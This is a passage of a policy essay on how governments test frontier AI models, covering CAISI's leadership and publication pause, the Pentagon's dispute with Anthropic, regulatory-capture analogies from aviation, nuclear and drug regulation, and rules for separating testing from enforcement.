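In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia repeatedly triggered MCAS until the aircraft crashed into the sea. In December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after MCAS activated in the same way. The two crashes killed 346 people.

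A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs to the FAA. The agency must review the assumptions behind a new critical feature before it delegates the checks, and it must approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The law also lets the FAA penalise managers who interfere with those employees, and it protects staff who report problems.

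Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the public interest is easy to identify here, since pilots should know about software that can force the nose down. The decision on the manual went against that interest, and Boeing has admitted the deception behind it. But deceiving a regulator once is not quite the same as capturing it. There is stronger evidence of capture in how FAA managers repeatedly overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, for example on protecting the rudder cables from engine debris. Boeing had also lobbied for a law, signed three weeks before the first crash, that pushed the FAA to delegate more. This looks like weak capture, because the FAA still did a great deal to keep flying safe.

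CAISI's staff run their own tests, so they depend less on developers than the FAA did on Boeing. A closer parallel is that Boeing changed MCAS after describing it to the training group. A developer can likewise change a model or its safeguards after testing ends, and the testers may not find out unless the developer tells them. The FAA's engineers also failed to pass what they knew to their own colleagues. Now that CAISI, the National Security Agency and several other agencies are involved in testing, one could easily fail to pass a warning about a model to the others.

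### Who controls CAISI?

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, but he left within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that this happened after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. But a department official told the Daily Signal that it had picked somebody else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still completing his paperwork (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

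Burns's removal looks more like hostility to one company than an ethics rule. A general concern about conflicts of interest would also apply to OpenAI, yet Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI, kept his senior job. But this is an inference from only two cases. The White House could have removed Burns to prevent capture, since he would have overseen tests of his former employers' models, and it may have held a director to a higher standard than his staff.

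Fall resigned in July after three months. An official said his appointment was "always intended to be temporary", according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote in one place that Fall had resigned and in another that he was "ousted". Public evidence supports only the resignation. Arvind Raman, who also runs CAISI's parent institute, NIST, became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

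In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's executive order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of them, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarises. The officials worried about people misusing advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

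The pause worried people in both parties. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible", while supporting the National Security Agency's part in the work (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Khanna asked why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which Trump had told it to study in his own AI plan.

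CAISI continued to publish some research, although some later reports said it had stopped. NIST's publication list includes assessments of three Chinese models released between June and August, as well as guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. The pause seems to have mainly affected reviews of American models. That benefits American developers, because the public hears about weaknesses in their Chinese rivals' models but not in theirs. Even so, the pause fails the last step of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture by industry. The officials who reportedly ordered it worked for the White House and gave a security reason, and there is no public evidence that a developer asked for it.

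In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told the AP they feared the administration might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

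The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. It sent a statement about its new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned. In October, a White House official had told The Information why three senior CAISI officials were due to move to the White House. The official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. The three would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help run CAISI, according to Reuters.

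Two news organisations, with different sources, describe much the same shift of control, and an official has given a reason for part of it. The shift and the pause on publication show that the White House can influence who runs CAISI and what the public learns from it. Nobody has identified a CAISI finding that officials changed.

The centre's new name is weaker evidence than it might seem, because in September Trump ordered every federal agency, not just the testers, to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST's general page on AI had the new title, *Super intelligence*, by 30 September, and Reuters was using CAISI's new name by 12 October, so CAISI probably changed its name between late September and 12 October.

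NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's official duties, which include testing models for security risks, protecting American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A tester with these duties may hesitate to announce that a leading American model is unsafe. The FAA had a similar duty to promote air travel until Congress removed it in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. CAISI's combination of duties is not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the government chose it openly.

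### The case for political control

The administration has a reasonable case for keeping some of this work secret. A report explaining how testers got past a model's safeguards could help criminals do the same, and a public threshold might show a foreign government what American agencies consider dangerous. Officials may also have to act within hours, as they believed they had to with Fable 5, and a decision that passes through several independent offices would probably come too late.

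There is also a democratic argument for letting elected officials decide how much delay or lost business a given risk justifies. CAISI's scientists can measure how well a model breaks into computers, but they have no special authority to make that decision. Voters didn't choose them and can't remove them, but can at least vote out a president who ignores a serious warning.

The arguments for political control and for secrecy are both stronger for decisions than for measurements. Elected leaders should decide what to do about a dangerous model, but that doesn't justify letting them dictate the testers' findings about how dangerous it is. Secrecy is easier to justify for the details of an attack than for the overall result of a test, and UK AISI has published some results without giving criminals usable instructions. If a warning is kept secret, voters also can't hold a president responsible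 for ignoring it.

The administration may not need to capture its testers, because it can ignore them. CAISI appears to have tested Fable 5 days before the model went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. According to Transformer, this seems to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between Sacks, the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and others close to the president. No law requires any of them to listen to CAISI. Even honest testing does little to protect the public if political leaders can ignore the results without anybody knowing.

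### Favours, conditions and secret flaws

A government that controls the timing of a launch can ask for something in return. Turner Loesel, of the free-market James Madison Institute, warned of this in May 2026 in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*. In Loesel's scenario, the first condition for approval is a safeguard against building cyberweapons, and a later administration asks the developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel cites China, where registration began as a light requirement and regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics.

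The US government is not publicly known to have attached a political condition to the release of a model. But it has attached an unusual condition to export licences, which BIS also handles. In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to make those sales. Sharing the revenue does not make the chips less useful to China's army, so the deal is good evidence that officials will trade a security permission for something else, though not that they have done so with AI testing.

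Choosing trusted partners gives officials a way to reward friends. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, the administration gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to its Democratic counterpart. In the other, it holds up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The administration's power to choose recipients is well documented, because it has sent developers messages naming those it approved. Outsiders can't check for favouritism while the administration withholds the names.

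Leaders may also go easy on a company because they want something from it. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute and, on the same day, announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The partnership was public, and governments have good reasons to use capable software. But a minister whose reform depends on a company's model has a reason to hope the institute finds nothing wrong with it.

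The last danger is that a government keeps a flaw secret for its own use. The National Security Agency decides which models count as covered, and it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for spying for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after somebody stole the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Hackers published the tool in April, and it was used in the WannaCry attack in May. The attack, which the US government blamed on North Korea, disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England because many computers still lacked the fix.

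American officials have a process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, and they published its rules later that year. They wrote those rules before AI jailbreaks were a concern. An agency that found a way past the safeguards on a foreign military's AI might well want to keep it secret, even though the same method could work on an American model. Testers with access to a model like Mythos could also use it to find flaws in other companies' software. No public evidence shows the agency doing either with an AI model, but WannaCry showed that a secret flaw can end up hurting people the agency was meant to protect.

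### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The clearest documented case of officials punishing an AI developer concerns military use rather than testing. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon made the designation formal in March.

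Congress created these powers mainly to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems, particularly technology from foreign adversaries. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with both the Pentagon and military contractors. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work almost immediately afterwards.

The Pentagon has a fair point that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces may use what they buy, and that is a good reason to choose another supplier. It is harder to see why a company that states its terms openly is a security threat. The government was already relying on Anthropic's models for classified work when the dispute began.

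Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's instruction to the agencies. She found that the company was likely to win and called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. Neither ruling was final, and the Center for American Progress described the administration as still fighting in federal court in August.

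This episode comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard than anything at CAISI. Officials stated publicly what they were doing and why, and a judge who examined the evidence thought they were probably punishing the company for its views. But the standard concerns the misuse of a power, and the power used here was over military purchasing. The episode shows that the administration was willing to use a security law against a developer it had quarrelled with, but not that the same motive lay behind the export controls on Fable 5 in June. Transformer wrote, however, that the quarrel made it hard to tell whether that decision was about safety.

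### What the First Amendment forbids

A developer that suspects punishment can rely on *NRA v. Vullo*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2024. Maria Vullo, then New York's insurance and banking regulator, allegedly met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in 2018. Lloyd's had been breaking New York insurance law. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, claimed Vullo told the executives she would go easier on these breaches if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups.

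The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA could sue, even though Lloyd's had broken the law and Vullo had authority over it. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten a company with legal action to punish or suppress somebody's speech. To decide whether an official made a threat, judges look at the official's power, the wording, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

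If an official offered a developer a quicker test in return for changing what its model says about the president, the developer would have a strong case under *Vullo*. The developer might first have to show that a model's answers count as speech, which American courts have not settled. Its own public statements clearly count. The ruling would also cover an official who threatened a developer to make it drop a customer over the customer's politics, and the customer could sue, as the NRA did.

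The ruling is much less useful against conditions unrelated to speech. A demand for a share of revenue or free computing power may break other laws, but *Vullo* does not forbid it. Officials who violate the ruling also may not be personally liable. In 2025 an appeals court dismissed the NRA's claim against Vullo personally because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 for her to know she was breaking it.

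An AI developer would find it even harder to prove that an official was punishing it. The NRA could describe a particular meeting and what Vullo allegedly offered there, but an official could punish a developer without offering anything, by asking for another week of testing, citing a classified concern and letting the launch date pass. The developer would have to persuade a judge that the concern was false, probably without seeing the evidence for it, while its next model was awaiting review by the same official.

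## Should testing and enforcement be kept apart, and by what rules?

An official who can both review a developer's next model and delay it has power that a court may never examine. One remedy is to have different people do the testing and the enforcement. Critics reply that this produces testers whom anyone can ignore and enforcers who don't understand what they are restricting.

### The case for separation

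A government can compel a company to hand over documents, and in the EU even a model's weights, but it can't compel an engineer to mention a hunch. The most useful remark in a meeting with testers may be something like "we never attacked it in Portuguese", and an engineer will say that more readily to another researcher than to somebody who can fine her employer. UK AISI recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading labs, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that this helped it build trust with companies. Four big developers agreed to give it models before launch. The companies' trust may owe as much to shared backgrounds as to the institute's lack of powers.

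Separating testing from enforcement also protects the science. Suppose an attack works in 3 of 40 attempts and the researcher doesn't know why. She would normally write that. But if the result might support a fine, an enforcement lawyer won't want the company's lawyers to be able to use her uncertainty, and may press her to leave it out.

A body that both tests models and enforces against them has a stake in the test results. It has a reason to find more faults if it has publicly accused a company, and a reason not to find any later in a model it has cleared. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a newsletter post sympathetic to the US testers, argued that their lack of regulatory powers removed most of the writer's worries about the politics of such an agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that safety institutes test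 models and regulators decide what to do about the results. If the tests didn't show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests or stronger safeguards before release.

### The case for combination

Few people know how to break a leading model's safeguards, and most of them work for developers. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* warns that enforcement means little if the only capable auditors work for the regulated companies. A government that splits its few experts between two agencies may end up with two weak teams.

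A combined body can also act faster, because the person who finds a dangerous flaw can speak directly to the person who can stop the launch. If they work at separate agencies, the tester has to summarize the finding in writing, may have to go through a security clearance check, and may be writing for a reader who doesn't see why the finding matters.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators can examine a system and warn about it but can't stop it, and they argue for a supervisor with the authority to do so. No law requires anyone to act on CAISI's findings, and a developer that knows a bad result will have no consequences has less reason to prepare for the test.

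Much of this disagreement depends on whether testers need engineers' help to find serious flaws. If good access to the model is enough, a body that both tests and enforces loses little when engineers stop volunteering information, but it loses a lot if its testers rely on hints. CAISI and UK AISI have both found flaws that developers missed, which suggests that access is a large part of what testers need. But those developers were also explaining how their systems worked, so nobody knows how well the same testers would do without that help.

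### Three agencies that governments split

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to keep it safe. In 1970 and 1971, small-scale experiments in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts expressed doubts about its cooling rules, and critics accused it of trying to suppress such doubts. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and responsibility for reactor development to a different agency.

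The new regulator no longer had to promote nuclear power, but it inherited its predecessor's staff and many of its habits. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling. The regulator did not warn other plants. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. A presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator.

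The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. One of its inspectors had visited a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the department replaced the service with separate offices for revenue, leasing and safety. It also made inspectors step aside when they had a personal connection to a company. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau had made limited progress in fixing long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

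Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. When an inspector reported in 2000 that Tokyo Electric Power had covered up cracks at Fukushima, officials gave the company his name. After the 2011 accident there, a parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made and concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. In 2012 Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

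The new authority was tougher. It kept reactors shut until they met stricter standards, and in 2024 it refused for the first time to let one restart, because an active fault might run beneath it. But the ministry kept some influence. In 2022 the public learned that the authority's staff had met ministry officials privately to discuss running old reactors for longer, and a year later parliament moved the limit on reactor lifetimes into a law that the ministry administers.

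These governments separated promotion from regulation, not testing from enforcement. All three new safety bodies could both inspect and punish. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own research office, and in 2014 Japan merged a separate technical organisation into its regulator to add expertise. For AI, the splits are a good argument for taking away CAISI's duty to ensure American dominance of standards. They don't show that a tester should be unable to impose fines, and if anything, these governments leaned towards keeping testing and enforcement together.

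The US National Transportation Safety Board is a closer comparison. It investigates crashes and can demand evidence, but it can't fine anybody. Congress moved it out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. The transportation secretary must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. By the board's own count, companies and agencies have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations, so a fact-finder without enforcement power can still have influence. But the board has the advantage of arriving after a crash, when the public is paying attention, while a tester warning about an unreleased model has no accident to cite.

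### A regulator that kept both jobs

The FDA, the US drug regulator, decides whether a company may sell a new drug and can act against companies that break the rules. It runs few of the tests itself. The company runs the trials and gives the agency detailed data on individual patients. The agency's reviewers analyse the data again, and inspectors visit some of the clinics. The company knows far more about the drug than the agency does, much as an AI developer knows more about its model, but it can't sell the drug until the reviewers are satisfied, so it can't win approval by withholding information.

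The arrangement doesn't stop every company from cheating. In the late 1980s, some makers of generic drugs passed off brand-name pills as their own in tests, and several FDA employees took illegal payments from the industry. A competitor that suspected favouritism hired private detectives, whose evidence helped start the investigation.

The FDA has also had trouble admitting its own mistakes. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA safety researcher, told the Senate that the office that had approved a drug also decided what to do about its dangers, so it had to contradict itself to act. In 2007, Congress gave the agency more power over drugs already on sale, and the FDA then promised its safety staff an equal voice in decisions about them. An AI regulator could build in a similar check from the start by assigning each released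 model to staff who had not cleared it.

Time pressure affects reviewers too. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the effect is real, it is a warning for AI testers with 30 days or less, since the FDA's standard review target is about ten months.

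The FDA is good evidence that one body can both test and enforce for decades without companies refusing to deal with it. It is weaker evidence that this would work for AI, because a drug doesn't change between trial and sale, and a company can make money from it for years after a slow review. Leading AI labs, by contrast, release a new model about every two months on average, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

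### Rules that could govern either arrangement

The rules about what passes between testers and enforcers probably matter more than whether they work in different buildings. Moving the testers achieves little if they can still send the enforcers everything they learn. A government could adopt most of the rules without reorganising anything.

A use restriction addresses developers' fear that their disclosures will become evidence by barring enforcers from using what a developer told the testers, or the developer's own copy of it. Exceptions would be listed, such as immediate danger to life, a deliberate lie, or a serious flaw left unrepaired after an agreed date. Some guilty companies will escape punishment under this rule. In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North, a former White House aide, limited immunity so that he would testify about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury convicted him in 1989,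 but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses. To avoid that problem, an AI enforcer would have to keep its investigators away from the testers' reports and be able to prove that it had done so.

Testers also need to know when they must report to the enforcers, and developers need to be able to predict when that will happen. A published severity threshold would help both, and it would make it harder for a minister to have a finding quietly reclassified. But such a threshold is hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed its cyber reporting law, nobody had settled which incidents counted as "critical". Publishing the threshold also shows attackers roughly what the government will tolerate, and a developer may describe its flaws so that they fall just below the threshold.

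A developer that mainly fears losing its launch date also needs time to fix the flaw. Security researchers already give makers of ordinary software this time. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw it has found. A few days or weeks may be enough for an unreleased model, which few outsiders can attack. After launch, each extra day is another in which a criminal could find the same method. The rule also has to define a repair, because a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts may be the best anybody can build.

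A conditional safe harbour is the best way to encourage reluctant developers to look for flaws. A developer would escape a penalty if it found a flaw through its own testing, reported it promptly and fully, and repaired it. Some careless companies would go unpunished, and a safe harbour without conditions could make companies more careless, as sweeping immunity seems to have done with American factories. Brundage and colleagues want similar protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice, but without creating a "liability gap". Protection for developers should have the same limit, so that an injured person can still sue even if the government has agreed not to penalise the developer.

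Written reasons and an appeal protect against arbitrary or political decisions. In June 2026 Anthropic had to respond to a spoken summary of the evidence. If officials had been required to write down what the jailbreak did and what fix would satisfy them, the company could have answered the claim or met the condition. A hearing takes time, and in an emergency the government may have to act first and explain afterwards. Some evidence will be secret, and although a judge can read it in private, the developer has to argue against something it hasn't seen.

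Publishing test results makes them harder to hide or soften. The FDA's experience shows why developers shouldn't be the only ones to describe their own tests. When the agency declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why, and for many years it kept most of these letters confidential. Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases, which covered only 14% of the agency's points. An AI tester can't publish a working attack, but Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company and the oversight body, and giving the public a statement of what the testers examined, concluded and couldn't assess. They would also let testers report "insufficient evidence", so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer remove sensitive details from a report but not unfavourable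 findings. Publication may still embarrass some developers into leaving a voluntary scheme.

Independent funding makes testers less dependent on the people they might upset. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a compulsory fund, whose administrator would choose the testers. They want to avoid what happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one credit-rating agency's rating could go to another. But the industry can still gain influence through such a fund. Every five years, Congress has to renew the fees that drug companies pay the FDA, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the companies. Government money instead gives influence to ministers, who can cut it. A budget fixed for several years would help, though it would also protect a bad tester.

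### What current proposals would change

The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to assess frontier models against the government's classified standard. These centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work under long-term government contracts that restrict their outside work, so they wouldn't depend on developers' money. The National Security Agency would no longer set and apply the standard without an outside check, but cleared officials would still make the final decision. The federation considers the added time and expense manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. But the Defense Department, which has been fighting Anthropic in court, would choose the assessors, so the plan protects better against capture by developers than against pressure from officials.

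Others want governments to license private verifiers to examine developers. California created an official designation for such verifiers in September 2026 but doesn't require developers to use them. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the verifiers' findings should be "evidence, not verdicts", leaving regulators, courts and insurers to decide what follows. This keeps testing apart from enforcement, but a verifier has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays it.

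In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed another private body, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. FINRA both examines its members and fines them, so a close copy would combine testing and enforcement outside government. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes dividing the work instead. Money from neutral sources would pay for defining what "safe" means, companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Companies would have to commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

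The most detailed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The largest developers would have to hire a private verifier licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI supports the bill's independent reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

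This bill contains several of the rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes written orders that must state their basis and the conditions for lifting them. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. These are big improvements on the June letter, although 45 days is still most of the time between two model releases.

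The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does much less to encourage candour. Developers' annual compliance audits would go to the attorney general and to state attorneys general who asked for them, and these officials could seek up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill's summary describes no safe harbour and no limit on how officials could use the audits. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already identified the weakness and recommended a good enough repair. That gives verifiers a reason to report every doubt, which is probably better than a reason to report none, but could make the serious doubts hard to pick out.

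The secretary's new power would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a future secretary might be able to avoid the hearing by sending a letter like Lutnick's, which cited foreign military intelligence and emerging technology.

Other federal proposals leave more of this question open. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, according to Transformer. A move to the Energy Department would separate CAISI from the officials who control exports, but a move to the War Department would bring it closer to those who designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, proposed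 continuous testing by government and outside groups. An aide said the enforcement mechanism would be worked out in later discussions and could include civil or criminal penalties, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Developers would need to know how the rules would be enforced before they could judge how openly to cooperate.

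Another proposal would make a CAISI test compulsory but give CAISI no power to block a release, and would let the developer launch if the testers missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that CAISI's staffing would limit how strong such a test could be. The requirement would at least guarantee testers access to the model without making them enforcers.

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, already divides the work between two offices. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general seeks penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The emergency office has no reason to build a case, which should make reporting easier. But the law lets it pass the reports to other state agencies and doesn't bar the attorney general from using them. The law also defines incidents narrowly.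 A jailbreak nobody has used would not normally count, so the law does little to get flaws reported before launch.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that California's law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, and that how the state sorts incident reports in the first years will affect its oversight long afterwards. A written rule on when reports go to the attorney general would be an easy improvement. Congress may supersede such a rule, since the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on incident reporting and audits for catastrophic risks.

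The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, called in 2024 for legal powers over access to AI models and over their release, but the same body doesn't have to hold both. Britain's air accident investigators can demand evidence and question witnesses, but they don't prosecute anybody. After a display aircraft crashed at Shoreham in 2015, killing 11 people, the police asked for the investigators' material. The High Court released the cockpit film but not the pilot's statements, because releasing those would make people less frank with investigators in future. Parliament could similarly let UK AISI demand access to a model, protect what engineers tell it, and give another body the power to block a launch. UK AISI might lose some of the goodwill it gets from testing by invitation, but a developer could no longer refuse it access because the US government asked.

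### A flaw found ten days before launch

Suppose that ten days before launch, an engineer finds a jailbreak that gives anybody working code for attacking hospital networks. The developer can build a patch in six days, whether or not it tells the government. If it does, the government's testers would need three more days to attack the patch. They would find that it fails when a user mixes two programming languages, and the developer would take another three days to close that gap and have it checked. The model would then be ready on day 12, two days late. If the developer tells nobody, it launches on day 10 without knowing about the gap.

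When one body both tests and enforces, as the EU's AI Office does, a developer's report could support a fine, and a mistake in answering a formal question could bring another. Without a use restriction and a safe harbour, the developer's lawyers might advise it to patch the model quietly. With them, it could send the engineer's notes the same afternoon and plan for a delay of about two days. It would still have to trust the evaluators' colleagues to obey the use restriction, so a court should be able to exclude evidence from a case team that had broken it.

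When one department both tests and enforces, as the US Commerce Department does, the same report could reach the secretary within hours. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. If the developer sees a one-in-four chance of similar treatment, disclosure adds an average of 4.5 days of delay to the two days it needs for the repair. Under the rules, CAISI would rate the flaw on a published scale and tell BIS that a serious flaw existed and when the repair was due. BIS would not receive the notes, and could act only if the developer tried to launch early or missed the date.

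With a tester like UK AISI, the developer has less to fear and is more likely to report the flaw. The institute finds the gap on day 9. Without the rules, the developer can still launch the next day. Under the rules, the institute would publish a warning that a serious flaw remained, without describing how to exploit it. It would also refer the finding, but no British regulator has general authority over AI models, so a published threshold would have little effect until Parliament created such a regulator.

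| Arrangement | Likely outcome without the rules | Likely outcome with the rules | If nobody can repair the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | Private patch; launch on day 10 with the gap | Early report; launch on day 12 without the gap | The body can block the launch, with written reasons and an appeal |
| One department | Private patch, or a report followed by an order of unknown length | Early report; launch on day 12 without the gap | The testers refer the flaw and the enforcers can block the launch |
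| No powers | Early report; the developer may launch on day 10 with a gap it knows about | Early report; launch on day 10 brings a public warning | The testers can warn, but the developer decides |

The outcomes depend on guesses about how a developer would behave, and a company that cares about its reputation might report the flaw under any of the arrangements. For a flaw the developer can repair, the rules matter more than the choice between one body and one department. A lack of power matters most in the last column. If the patch would take six months and the developer refuses to wait, UK AISI can tell hospitals to prepare for an attack, but it can't stop the launch.
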